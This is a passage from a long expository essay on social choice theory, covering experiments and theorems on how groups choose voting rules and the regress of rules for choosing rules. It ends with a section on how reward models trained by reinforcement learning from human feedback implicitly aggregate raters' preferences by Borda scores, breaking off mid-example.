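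The best evidence of such an attachment comes from the members who stood to gain €14. A threshold of one vote was best both for them and for the group, yet 6% of their proposals were for simple majority. Some of this small share may be error, since these members also cast 3% of their votes against a change that would have paid them €14.

In a third version, another 55 people voted under a simple majority rule they had not chosen. Those who would lose €1 voted for the change 11 percentage points more often than in the second version. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that people who had already proposed a generous rule may have felt entitled to vote selfishly. Average payoffs were somewhat higher when groups chose their own rule, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

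These results fit poorly with Koray's model, which derives a person's ranking of the rules from their ranking of the options. Engelmann and Grüner's participants were more generous when choosing rules than when choosing options, so one ranking does not fully account for both choices. The participants were also less certain than Koray's voters about which outcome each rule would produce. Follow-up experiments that removed some of this uncertainty had similar results, although several participants had trouble understanding them.

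Self-interest was much stronger in an experiment by Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?* Their 150 participants, in groups of three, had to decide whether to carry out a project that would benefit some members and hurt others. In each round they chose between two of four methods:

- a simple majority vote;
- a coin toss;
- no project at all;
- a "bidding" method, in which members state what the project is worth to them and make or receive payments designed to reward honesty.

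In the last six rounds, participants knew their own gain or loss before choosing a method. Those who would lose from the project overwhelmingly chose to have no project when that was an option, and those who would lose €2 or €7 always did. The same people had shown no such pattern in earlier rounds, when they chose before learning what they would gain or lose. Supporters of the project preferred a coin toss to no project, but both sides generally preferred a vote to a coin toss.

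Hoffmann and Renes also tested whether a concern for fairness affected participants' choices. The payments in the bidding method reduced inequality in some versions of the experiment and increased it in another, but participants were no more likely to choose the method when it reduced inequality. This is evidence against one kind of concern for others, the wish to reduce inequality. It is weaker evidence about whether people choose voting rules on principle, because, as Hoffmann and Renes note, participants may have considered all the methods equally fair as procedures.

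Legislators often choose procedures when they already know what they want. Engelmann and Grüner point to the US Congress, which sets many of its procedures case by case, and quote the former House minority leader Robert Michel: "Who rules House procedures rules the House". Their results suggest that some members might still accept a rule that leaves them slightly worse off, but few would do so when much is at stake.

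### Choosing a rule before learning one's interests

People who don't yet know their interests cannot choose a rule to win a particular decision, so their choices are better evidence of the results they expect in general and of what they think makes a good rule.

In their first twelve rounds, Hoffmann and Renes's participants overwhelmingly preferred voting or bidding to a coin toss or no project. They also seemed to judge the rules by experience. In theory, bidding should always have produced more for the group than voting. But when gains and losses were symmetric, participants' actual behavior gave the group an average of €1.18 per round under bidding and €1.34 under voting, and support for bidding was particularly low. Barbera and Jackson's voters calculate their exact chances under every threshold, but people with some experience of a rule may instead judge it by how it has worked.

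People also adjust thresholds to what is at stake. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues had participants choose a voting rule knowing the possible gains and losses but not which would be their own. On average, participants shifted the rule toward protecting a minority with a lot at stake. But according to Hoffmann and Renes, these groups still lost more than a third of the gains they could have expected because of poorly chosen rules.

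*Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Weber 2014) provides stronger evidence that people care about something besides outcomes. Its 223 participants chose voting systems for an assembly in which groups of different sizes each had one representative. They picked between two lists of the combinations of groups that could pass a proposal. About half knew which group they would belong to, and those participants mostly chose the system that favored their group.

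The others did not know their group. Weber had 54 of them choose between systems that gave them almost the same chance of getting their way and satisfied about the same number of people on average, so neither self-interest nor concern for other people's payoffs gave them a reason to prefer one. Yet in 63% of direct comparisons, they preferred systems that made a group's power proportional to its size over systems that made it proportional to the square root of its size.

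Weber suggests that proportional power may match people's intuitive sense of a good voting system. The participants had not heard the theories behind the systems, so they were not repeating an argument for either one. But 19 of the 54 said they had chosen more or less at random, and 63% is not a strong preference.

Values can also influence the choice of a rule through its outcomes. For *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023) ran 12 sessions in Britain and France, each with 21 participants. Each participant had a position on a line and earned more the closer the winning candidate was to it. Participants held four elections under plurality and four under *approval voting*, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most support wins. They then chose between the two rules for further elections, once after learning their new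 position and once before.

Participants earned the same on average under both rules, but approval voting spread the earnings more evenly. Over four elections, an average of 19 of the 21 participants earned something under approval voting, compared with 17.6 under plurality. When participants did not know their position, those with the most egalitarian views about society were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose approval voting than those with the least egalitarian views.

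When participants did know their position, the effect of egalitarian views was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The effect of their own expected gain was about 30 points, but it was also just short of significance. The experiment therefore doesn't show which motive is stronger, or even that knowing their position makes people's values matter less.

Egalitarian views made no difference to participants' choice of rule in the sessions where the two rules had produced similar results. Bol and colleagues conclude that egalitarians chose approval voting because it had led to more equal earnings, not because they thought it a fairer procedure.

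### Surveys and roll calls

Outside the laboratory, self-interest and principle are harder to separate. *Citizens’ preferences about voting rules*, by Blais, Laslier and colleagues, reports an online study conducted during the 2012 French presidential election. Participants voted for the real candidates under four different rules and then said which rule they liked most. They preferred rules that helped their favorite candidate, and ideology mattered too. But people who support the same candidate often share values as well, so some of what looks like self-interest may be principle. Bol and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning positions at random.

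Referendum totals are even weaker evidence of voters' motives. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting, but we can't tell from the results how many of them expected their own side to benefit.

Barbera and Jackson suggested testing their model with roll-call votes in the US Senate. The test would use each senator's votes on past bills to estimate how likely that senator is to favor change. Senators with higher estimates should be more likely to oppose proposals to raise the requirement for ending debate from three fifths to two thirds.

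However, the predicted pattern would not be strong evidence for the model, because it could also appear if senators cared only about the current dispute. The majority party largely controls which bills come to a vote, so its members tend to support more of them. They also have an immediate interest in a lower threshold.

A better test would follow senators whose party moves between the majority and the minority. Those who care only about the next decision should change their view of the threshold each time. Those who care about their success over many years should change it less, since they can expect to be on both sides. Senators who hold their view on principle should not change it at all, but they would be hard to distinguish from those thinking about the long term. Some Senate Republicans may have kept the legislative filibuster because they believe in it, and others because they expect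 to need it.

### Which formal results depend on the assumption

The experiments suggest that people judge rules largely by outcomes, though often by other people's outcomes as well as their own. Koray's theorem needs the stronger assumption that voters rank the rules exactly as they rank the options those rules would choose. Without it, a rule's choice among rules doesn't determine its choice among options, and the proof can't use self-selection to derive independence. Hermida-Rivera's result about uniform random dictatorship has the same weakness.

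But dropping the assumption doesn't help ordinary rules pass a test that covers every case. If voters may rank the rules in any order, they may all rank the same rival first, and a rule that always follows unanimous preferences must then choose that rival over itself. Even a dictatorship fails if the dictator prefers majority rule.

Principle can still help a group keep its rule. If most members of a committee judge rules on their merits, as Houy's voters do, and consider majority rule the right way to decide, majority rule will choose itself, whatever the members want from the next decision.

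Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem hold regardless of motives, because they make no assumption about why voters rank the options as they do. If members can rank three or more voting rules in any order, and any of those rules can win, the only strategy-proof way to pick a definite winner is still a dictatorship. Majority preferences among the rules can still form a cycle.

Some of Barbera and Jackson's examples of instability are much more sensitive to voters' motives. In their five-voter society, the three voters who replace simple majority each gain only a tiny amount from the change. If one of them likes majority rule enough to give up that gain, the other two cannot lower the threshold, and simple majority becomes self-stable. It seems quite plausible that a voter would do this, since Engelmann and Grüner's participants were most willing to give up an advantage when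 it was small.

The eleven reformers who could overcome a two-thirds requirement also need all eleven votes. But when opinions are less extreme, they have much more to gain from the lower threshold, so refusing would take more commitment.

A voting rule that is stable when people care only about getting their own way may also be abandoned if its members care about principle. For example, a group might use simple majority rule and require a unanimous vote to change it. If all members came to believe that minorities deserve more protection, they could unanimously adopt a higher threshold. But some member would always expect to get their way less often under the new threshold, and that member could block the change if the loss mattered more to them than the principle.

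## When the rule for choosing rules is itself chosen, level after level

A group that votes on its voting rule can also vote on the rule for that vote, then on the rule for that one, and so on. The options, such as candidates or closing times, are level zero. A level-one rule chooses among the options, a level-two rule among the level-one rules, and a level-k rule among the rules at level k − 1. If the same few methods are available at every level, the Borda rule at level two counts points for level-one rules instead of options.

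Every rule, at any level, eventually leads to some option. If all the rules at one level lead to the same option, every rule at the next level leads there too, because it can only choose one of those rules. Voters who care only about outcomes are then indifferent among the rules at all higher levels, and the group can stop choosing rules. Theorists call this *regress convergence*.

A menu of two majority-based rules always converges by level two if the number of voters is odd. In the nineteen-voter example, the Borda rule chose *a* and a Condorcet-consistent rule chose *b*. Ten voters prefer *b*, so at level two both rules choose the Condorcet-consistent rule over the Borda rule. Because they agree, the hierarchy converges, and the outcome is *b*.

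If every rule chooses a different option and then chooses itself, the levels settle nothing. Diss and colleagues give an example with eleven voters:

| | 3 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | b | b | c | a |
| Second | c | a | a | c |
| Worst | a | c | b | b |

The Borda rule chooses *a*, plurality chooses *b* and antiplurality chooses *c*. Each rule chooses itself at level two and at every level above. All three pass the test of self-selection at this profile, so moving up a level would never settle a group's disagreement.

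### The 41 voters, level by level

The profile of 41 voters at which no rule selected itself shows how much depends on the treatment of ties. At level one, Borda and plurality chose *a* and antiplurality chose *c*, which 21 of the voters prefer to *a*. If tied rules share their points equally, the higher levels go as follows:

| Level | Borda leads to | Plurality leads to | Antiplurality leads to |
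|---|---|---|---|
| One | a | a | c |
| Two | c | c | a |
| Three | c | a | c |
| Four and above | c | a | c |

Level two is the vote in which Borda and plurality chose antiplurality, while antiplurality produced a tie between the other two. At level three, the odd rule out is the level-two antiplurality rule, which leads to *a* and has 20 supporters. The scores are:

| Counting method at level three | Points for the odd rule | Points for each of the other two | Result |
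|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20 | 10.5 | a |
| Borda | 40 | 41.5 | c |
| Antiplurality | 20 | 31 | c |

Under the Borda count, for example, the 21 voters who prefer *c* give 1.5 points to each of the two rules that lead to it, and the other 20 voters give each of those rules 0.5 points. Each of the two rules therefore gets 31.5 + 10 = 41.5 points, while the odd rule gets 40.

At level four, plurality is the odd one out, but that rule again has 20 supporters. The scores are therefore the same as at level three, and the pattern repeats forever. Plurality keeps leading to *a* because the 20 voters who want *a* have only one rule to support, while the other 21 divide their points between two.

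Under the other convention, which gives each top-tied rule a full point, all three methods chose antiplurality, so they all lead to *c* at level two and the hierarchy closes.

If the voters must rank the rules without ties, the result depends on how they order rules they are indifferent between. Suppose they split about evenly over that order at level two, so that plurality and Borda again lead to *c* and antiplurality to *a*, and then all rank Borda above plurality at level three. Borda gets 21 first places to antiplurality's 20, the most Borda points (62 to 40) and no last places, so all three rules choose it and lead to *c*. But if the voters always put Borda first, plurality second and antiplurality third among rules they are indifferent between, the hierarchy never closes, because from level two on, Borda and antiplurality lead to *a* and plurality leads to *c*.

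### How often the levels can converge

With these three rules and a large electorate, voters who rank the rules without ties can nearly always make the hierarchy close. It has already closed if all three rules agree at level one. Otherwise, suppose two rules lead to *x* and the third to *y*.

If a majority prefers *x*, all voters can rank the same one of the two *x* rules above the other. That rule then gets a majority of first places, gets no last places, and wins the Borda count, so all three methods choose it and the hierarchy closes on *x*.

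If a majority prefers *y*, plurality chooses the rule that leads to *y*, because more than half of the voters rank that rule first. Borda also chooses it if voters divide evenly between the two rules that lead to *x*. At least two rules then lead to the majority's preferred option, so the hierarchy closes at most one level later.

The regress cannot end on the option that the majority likes less. If only one rule leads to the majority's option, plurality chooses that rule. If two rules do, the third gets 2 Borda points from each of fewer than half of the voters and none from the rest. Its score is therefore below average, so Borda chooses one of the other two.

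Apart from exact ties, closing is impossible only when the three rules choose three different options. Diss and colleagues found that this happens in 1.2% of divisions under impartial anonymous culture, so the hierarchy can close in the other 98.8%. Diss and Merlin's figures for impartial culture put the share that can close at 98.2%.

These percentages are high partly because the test requires only that some way of ordering equally good rules would make the levels converge. The 41 voters could easily order them in another way. The voters must also care only about outcomes at every level.

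Convergence also does not show that the group has found the best option. Suppose that six of fifteen voters rank *a* over *b* over *c*, four rank *b* over *c* over *a*, three rank *b* over *a* over *c*, and two rank *c* over *a* over *b*. Plurality, Borda and antiplurality all choose *b*, so the hierarchy closes at level one. But in pairwise votes, *a* beats *b* by 8 to 7 and *c* by 9 to 6. If the menu had included a Condorcet-consistent rule, that rule would have chosen *a*, and the voters would still have had to settle which rule to use.

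A longer menu can also make convergence impossible. If the menu includes the dictatorships of two voters with different favorites, then at every level each dictator can choose a rule that leads to their own favorite.

### When voters judge each level on principle

Voters who care about procedures for their own sake may still disagree once every rule leads to the same option. For example, the members of a club might all want majority rule for admitting new members but disagree about whether the founders or the whole club should choose that rule.

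Houy's thesis, *On the stability of procedures and constitutions in social choice theory* (2005), considers the extreme case of this possibility, assuming no connection between people's rankings at different levels. A rule for choosing among options can only return options, so it cannot return itself. The thesis therefore defines a constitution as a sequence of rules, one for each level.

A constitution can then fail in ways that Koray's model excludes. In one example from the thesis, each of two people prefers the other's dictatorship, so each dictatorship chooses the other and neither is stable. In Koray's model, a dictatorship always chooses itself.

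Houy (2004) showed in *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions stable* that no menu of different neutral rules always leads to exactly one stable arrangement.

Two neutral rules that each name a single winner can both choose themselves. Suppose the two rules choose different options at a profile with as many options as there are rules on the menu. We can replace the options with the names of the rules, giving each of the two rules' names to the option it chose. Because the rules are neutral, both will choose themselves if the voters rank the rules in this pattern. Voters who judge rules on principle could hold any rankings of them, including these.

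Houy finds that a weaker condition can be met, but meeting it no longer rules out multiple solutions once the condition is extended to higher levels. The result is strongest for a group whose members could hold any combination of views about procedure. In practice, someone who wants majority rule for ordinary decisions will often want it for choosing rules too, and the theorem does not measure how common the bad cases would be among such people.

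### Amendment rules above amendment rules

Constitutions rarely specify more than two levels. Barbera and Jackson credit Randy Calvert with observing that a group could add a threshold for amending the pair (s, S), then another above that, and that it would be interesting to know when the sequence can be cut short. Their own two-threshold constitutions effectively use S at every higher level.

In *Stability of Constitutions*, Kultti and Miettinen (2009) study constitutions with any number of levels, in which voters use each rule to decide on the one below it. They prove that all stable constitutions have roughly the same rule from the second level up, and offer this as one explanation of why constitutions usually have only two rules.

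A third level that is easier to satisfy than the second undermines the second, as the five-voter society shows. Three of its members want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions from 3 to 2. A unanimity requirement stops them only if they cannot remove it. If changing that requirement takes just three votes, they can first replace unanimity with simple majority and then lower the ordinary threshold. The US Senate's nuclear option works in much the same way.

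### What a single decision-maker can do

The regress also arises when one person decides alone. Someone who lacks the time or ability to find the best action could look for the best method of deciding, but finding that method may be just as hard. Economists who model limited rationality by assuming that people choose the best method therefore seem to contradict themselves, and adding more levels only moves the contradiction to the top level.

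Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addresses this by continuing the regress transfinitely. After levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, he adds a level that takes account of all of them, and then more levels above that. The resulting model covers all the person's options as that person perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions, and the person must choose whatever seems best. Lipman concludes that modeling limited rationality this way involves no inconsistency.

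Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers a person unsure which theory of rational choice is correct. They could use a meta-theory to decide how to act under that uncertainty, but they may also be unsure which meta-theory is correct, and so on up a hierarchy of theories. Trammell shows that under certain conditions, the hierarchy converges to a precise value for each act in any finite set. The main condition is that the values be cardinal, meaning they measure how much better one act is than another. The other conditions are too weak to single out a particular decision theory, and can be weaker still if the regress continues beyond all finite levels. The results also apply to uncertainty about morality.

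Averaging shows how such convergence can work. Suppose one theory assigns an act a value of 0 and another assigns it 10. One meta-theory weights the two theories 60% and 40%, and a second weights them 40% and 60%, so their averages are 4 and 6. Averaging 4 and 6 with the same weights gives 4.8 and 5.2, and repeating the step gives 4.96 and 5.04. The values approach 5, which is a *fixed point* because further averaging leaves it unchanged.

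Lipman's solution is hard to extend to a group because it depends on one person's view of what is best. A group has no such view until it combines its members' opinions, and if it adopts one member's view instead, that member becomes a dictator.

Trammell's approach seems more promising, but to average its members' judgments, a group would need to put them on a common scale and decide how much weight each member gets, which is already a choice of aggregation rule. Most voting rules also start from rankings and return a single winner, so they cannot return a compromise value between *a* and *c*.

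If the menu includes a lottery, the rules can give different results at every finite level. Suppose the 41 voters choose only between *a* and *c*, and their menu consists of simple majority and uniform random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn voter decides. Simple majority chooses *c*, while the random draw gives *a* a chance of 20/41, or 49%. At level two, the 20 voters who want *a* prefer the draw and the other 21 prefer majority rule. Majority rule therefore selects itself, and *c* wins. Drawing a voter selects the level-one draw with probability 20/41, and *a* then wins with probability 20/41, so its overall chance falls to 24%. It is 12% at level three and below 1% at level seven. The difference between the two rules never disappears, but it soon becomes too small to matter much.

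## Ending the regress without another vote

Adding levels of voting settles the choice of a voting rule only if the rules converge. If they don't, the group has to end the regress without another vote, and economists and legal philosophers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Unanimous consent

If every member agrees to a voting rule, no one has to live under a rule they rejected, so no one has reason to ask what gave the others the right to impose it. Buchanan and Tullock called unanimity "one means of escape" from the regress.

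The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person expects to lose when others make decisions against their wishes. These fall as a decision needs more people's agreement, and reach zero when it needs everyone's. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the requirement approaches unanimity. A rational person wants the rule with the lowest total cost, so the rule they prefer depends on the type of decision. They may want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, but a much lower threshold will do for most public services.

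The members of a group can therefore agree unanimously to make most later decisions by less than unanimous votes. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about simple majority among the possible thresholds, and considered 51% not much better than 49%.

Unanimity gives every member a veto, and a member who knows this can demand most of the benefit in return for agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock concede that in a sizable group, agreement would be almost impossible. They partly answer this problem in their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* by arguing that those who gain from a change can compensate those who lose. If a factory's smoke damages nearby homes, a tax on the homeowners could pay the factory's owners to install cleaner equipment, and everyone could accept the deal.

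But the same example shows how strongly unanimity favors the status quo. The homeowners have to pay because the factory is already free to pollute. If the factory had needed their permission, it would have had to pay them. Compensation can also encourage members to hold out for a larger payment.

Unanimity needs no further rule if all members in fact prefer the same voting rule, because every voting rule that respects unanimous preferences would choose it at any level. If they disagree, requiring unanimity is just one more way of deciding, and a member who believes in majority rule can ask who chose that requirement. Buchanan and Tullock assume the requirement "without elaboration", and Barbera and Jackson describe them as stepping around the problem.

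Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "unanimity". It can mean that the whole political body must authorize an action, as Buchanan and Tullock use it, or that any number of people who agree may go ahead on their own. The second kind gives holdouts no veto, but it only works if the others can leave them out. Chess club members who want majority rule can start another club, whereas a country cannot fill the same seats in parliament under two different rules.

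### Not knowing one's own position

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to agree on a constitution more easily than on later decisions, because they don't yet know which side they will be on. People choosing a constitution are like players discussing the rules of a game before they can tell which rules will help them. To gain from a biased rule, a person would have to predict which issues will come up and how they will turn out. The gain on those issues would also have to outweigh the loss from using a worse rule for everything else, and everyone else would have to accept the biased rule.

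Uncertainty can produce agreement in Barbera and Jackson's five-voter society, which could not otherwise settle on a threshold. Suppose its members know the five probabilities of favoring change but not whose is whose, and each member is equally likely to have any of the five. Each then expects to get their way 69% of the time under a threshold of 3, 64% under 4 and 62% under 2. All five would choose 3, which is simple majority.

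The agreement lasts only until the members learn their own probabilities, when three of them vote to lower the threshold to 2. Barbera and Jackson mention a vote behind such a "veil of ignorance" only as a possible starting point, since a rule chosen that way must still be self-stable to survive. The five could protect their choice by also agreeing, before they learn their probabilities, that changing it will take a unanimous vote.

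People must also agree about what is unknown and how much risk to accept. Suppose three people know that two of them will always want the same thing and the third will always want the opposite, but nobody knows who the third will be. Majority rule would satisfy more of them on average than picking one of them at random to make each decision, but the third person would lose every time. Someone who mainly fears that outcome would prefer random selection. Anyone who already suspects they are the third person has good reason to reject majority rule.

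Buchanan and Tullock reply that any remaining differences are about how the rules will work in practice, and that people can settle these by analysis and discussion. That may be true when people differ in their forecasts, but it is less convincing when they differ in their attitudes to risk. In Weber's experiment, participants who did not know which group they would belong to still disagreed about the best voting system, although they had little at stake.

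Buchanan and Tullock also admit that their theory has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if one side is already dominant and can count on lasting coalitions. They add that some movement between groups may be enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent. Still, this is a serious limitation, because the choice of voting rule probably matters most to people who expect to be in a permanent minority.

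### Standards of fairness and welfare

Another option is to ask which rule is best, whatever the members would vote for. If everyone has the same amount at stake, for example, simple majority satisfies the most people on average. A rule justified this way doesn't depend on any procedure for choosing it, so the regress never starts.

People disagree about standards as well as rules. In the group of three, majority rule satisfies more people, but the random draw gives each person an equal say. Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, notes that one person may consider a procedure right because it is the most democratic, another because it is the most likely to find the correct answer, and a third because it best follows the will of the people. If the group votes on which standard to use, it needs a rule for that vote.

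Some standards may still be better than others despite this disagreement, and different standards can rule out some of the same options. In the five-voter society, all five members do better under a threshold of 2 than under 1, so a threshold of 1 is hard to defend on any grounds. The choice between 2 and 3 is harder because some members gain and others lose. Judging which is better overall requires comparing different people's gains and losses, which many economists are unwilling to do. Someone who makes that comparison may have good reasons for preferring 3, but the group still needs a way to act if some members reject those reasons.

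### Acceptance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart ended the regress with a fact about how people behave. In Hart's theory, a legal system has a *rule of recognition*, which determines what counts as law. This rule has authority because people and officials accept and use it, not because a higher rule makes it valid.

*The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) defends a version of this theory in which acceptance can also make other rules valid directly. Suber argues that if every law had to get its validity from an earlier law, no legal system could have begun. The United States Constitution, for instance, took effect without meeting the amendment rule of the Articles of Confederation, so that rule cannot explain why the Constitution became law, but people's acceptance of the Constitution can.

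Acceptance is a practice rather than a vote, so it needs no voting rule. The theory is somewhat vague, however, because it doesn't specify exactly how many people must accept a rule. If officials are split between two rival rules, the theory may give no clear answer until one side prevails. It is also of little help to a new group that has no established practice.

More importantly, acceptance explains a rule's authority but doesn't show that the rule is good. People may accept a rule because they are misinformed about their own interests or because they fear violence. Suber calls these pathological kinds of acceptance, which compromise both the legality and the legitimacy of the system. But the theory doesn't have to justify the rules it identifies, so people can use it to recognize a rule as law while arguing that the rule is unjust and should change.

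### Rules that govern their own amendment

Many constitutions have a clause that sets out how to amend them. If the clause also applies to itself, the constitution needs no higher rule for changing the clause. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that such a clause cannot apply to itself.

Suppose a club's charter requires a unanimous vote for any amendment, and the members vote unanimously to require only two thirds in future. *Self-Application*, a chapter of Suber's book on the paradox, explains Ross's argument by treating such a change as a logical inference:

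1. An amendment is valid if and only if all members approve it.
2. All members have approved a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the members approve it.
3. Therefore, the new clause is valid.

Under the first premise, only unanimous amendments are valid, but under the conclusion, a two-thirds vote is enough. A valid inference from consistent premises cannot contradict one of them, so this inference is invalid. Ross concluded that the amendment must be invalid too.

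Against the objection that the old and new clauses are never in force at the same time, Ross argued that the new clause gets all its authority from the old one, so the old one must remain as a premise. To explain how amendment clauses do change, he proposed an unwritten higher rule that permits the change. Nobody could amend that rule, because there would be no rule above it.

Suber considers this higher rule an unnecessary invention. In Suber's view, self-amendment may well be contradictory, but law can tolerate the contradiction because legal validity depends on what people accept. When Suber wrote, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and nobody had challenged the practice in court.

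There may be no contradiction. The old clause could mean that amendments need unanimity until a valid amendment changes the requirement, and the new clause could mean that two thirds is enough from then on, which is compatible with the old one. Suber argues that replies of this kind don't work if legal change has to follow Ross's model, in which a conclusion cannot hold once its premises no longer do. But he also suspected that a logic that tracks time might remove the contradiction.

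Ross's argument does not count against rules that choose themselves. If the club votes unanimously to keep its unanimity rule, the conclusion agrees with the premise. The difficulty arises only when a rule authorizes its own replacement, as when the Borda rule chose a Condorcet-consistent rule over itself.

Ross also argued that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself, just as the sentence "This very statement is false" has no definite subject. Hart replied that a clause does have a definite subject if it covers other provisions as well as itself, and Ross later narrowed his claim.

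A British court case tested self-amendment. The Parliament Act 1911 allowed most bills to become law without the consent of the House of Lords, the upper chamber, if the House of Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to shorten the procedure itself to two sessions and one year. Parliament later banned fox hunting under the shorter procedure. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of hunting argued before the judges of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, that the 1949 Act was invalid and so the ban was too.

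The challengers lost in all three courts, and all fourteen judges found the 1949 Act valid. The Court of Appeal, in *Regina on the Application of Jackson and others v HM Attorney General*, relied partly on debates from the time, which showed that Parliament had understood that the 1911 Act could be used to amend itself. The case supports Suber's view that self-amendment is lawful in practice, but it doesn't settle Ross's logical puzzle, because the dispute was about what the 1911 Act allowed.

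The case also raised the question of whether such a procedure can limit itself. The 1911 Act does not let the Commons use the procedure to extend the maximum life of a parliament beyond five years. But if the procedure can amend itself, the Commons could perhaps remove that exception first and then postpone an election. *The definition of Parliament after Jackson* reports that the judges disagreed about whether the Commons alone could extend a parliament's life. It argues that the logic of the ruling suggests the Commons could, although most of the judges resisted that conclusion.

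### Counting results instead of choosing a procedure

Dietrich proposes a way for a group to decide even if it never agrees on a procedure. The premise is that the group's own judgments about procedures should determine how it decides. Dietrich sees two problems with respecting those judgments by voting on the procedure first. People who cannot agree on a procedure are unlikely to agree on how to choose one, and a procedure that wins narrowly is still controversial.

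Each member instead submits both a ballot and the procedure they think is right. Let x be the profile of ballots and fᵢ the procedure that member i submits. The legitimacy of an option y is

L(y) = the number of members i for whom fᵢ(x) = y,

and the group chooses the option with the highest legitimacy. Dietrich calls this the *counting rule*.

In one of Dietrich's examples, thirty people choose among four candidates. Fourteen think plurality is the right procedure, eight favor the Borda rule, and eight favor the Hare system (instant runoff). Candidate 1 wins under plurality, and candidate 2 wins under the other two. A plurality vote on procedures would choose plurality and so elect candidate 1. The counting rule elects candidate 2, because sixteen people favor procedures under which candidate 2 wins.

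If more than half of the members think the same procedure is right, the counting rule always gives that procedure's result. Dietrich also proves that it is the only method that meets four conditions:

- It works for every combination of ballots and procedures, provided the procedures apply to those ballots.
- It doesn't matter who submits which procedure.
- If an option is winning or tied for the win, and one more member switches to a procedure that leads to it, it becomes the only winner.
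- Only the results of the procedures count, and the method treats all options alike.

The last condition is not always reasonable. Suppose one member's procedure leads to building two houses, another's to one house and a third's to none. The counting rule gives a three-way tie, although one house is the obvious compromise. Dietrich therefore defends the rule only when the group should not assume that some options are closer together than others, as in an election between candidates.

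The counting rule is also easy to manipulate. A supporter of candidate 1 can claim to believe in plurality. Dietrich suggests asking people for their procedures before they know what they will be deciding, which relies on uncertainty much as Buchanan and Tullock do. The group could also ban dictatorships, since members would be tempted to name themselves as dictator, but then it would have to agree on which procedures to ban.

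The counting rule resembles plurality because it considers only the procedure each person likes best. In the nineteen-voter example, plurality, runoff, Borda and a Condorcet-consistent rule all choose different options. If six voters judged plurality right, five runoff, four Borda and four the Condorcet-consistent rule, the counting rule would choose plurality's winner, even if the other thirteen voters thought plurality was the worst of the four. Dietrich acknowledges that taking such views into account would bring back the usual difficulties of combining rankings.

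Dietrich derives the counting rule from a premise, so the group doesn't have to vote on the rule. But a member can reject the premise, for instance because they think people have poor judgment about procedures or that some procedures are wrong however many people support them. The proposal is most useful for groups that already accept that everyone's view of the procedure should count equally.

### Deciding, lasting and being justified

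The regress seems so hard to stop partly because it combines three demands: that the group reach a decision, that its rule last, and that the rule be justified.

A group can reach a decision as long as enough people go along with some procedure. California's voters could lower the threshold for school bonds without first settling why a simple majority should be enough to do so. The rule does not even have to last, since the five-voter society can make ordinary decisions while its threshold keeps switching between 2 and 3.

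A rule lasts if the people who could replace it don't want to, or if those who want to replace it lack the votes. It may still be a bad rule, like the threshold of 14 that a single conservative among sixteen members could keep in place.

The regress is hardest to escape when justifying a rule, because winning a vote counts in the rule's favor only if there is some reason to respect that vote. Holding another vote to provide the reason raises the same question. The group needs an argument for the rule, such as that everyone consented to it, that they would choose it without knowing their own interests, or that it serves them best overall. Simple majority has such an argument in the five-voter society, since all five would choose it if they didn't know their own positions, but three of them will still vote to replace it once they know those positions.

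## How the aggregation rule in AI systems is chosen now

Companies that build AI systems also have to combine many people's judgments. A chatbot has to answer even when people disagree about the best answer, and developers often shape its answers using the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people. This requires an *aggregation rule*, a method that turns many people's judgments into one decision or trained behavior. Voting rules are one kind. In the cases below, the developers or their research partners picked the rule, and in the most common case the rule was a by-product of a statistical technique.

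### Training on people's comparisons

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. An answer gets only one score, however much the raters disagree about it.

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers y to z is

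σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. This method treats a six-to-four split as a sign that one answer is slightly better, even if the raters are two groups who want different things.

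*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the training data. In its example, a college admissions chatbot learns from the choices of customers who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about grants for poorer students. The reward model is trained on their choices but not their incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The paper proves that a reward model trained without the hidden context ranks answers by their Borda scores.

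Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer y to z.

The left side is how often the model predicts that y will beat a randomly drawn answer, and the right side is how often y actually does. The left side increases with y's score, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates. Those win rates are Borda scores on a different scale, because the Borda rule gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

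One of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples amounts to ten raters with these rankings of three answers:

| | 6 raters | 3 raters | 1 rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | b |
| Worst | c | a | a |

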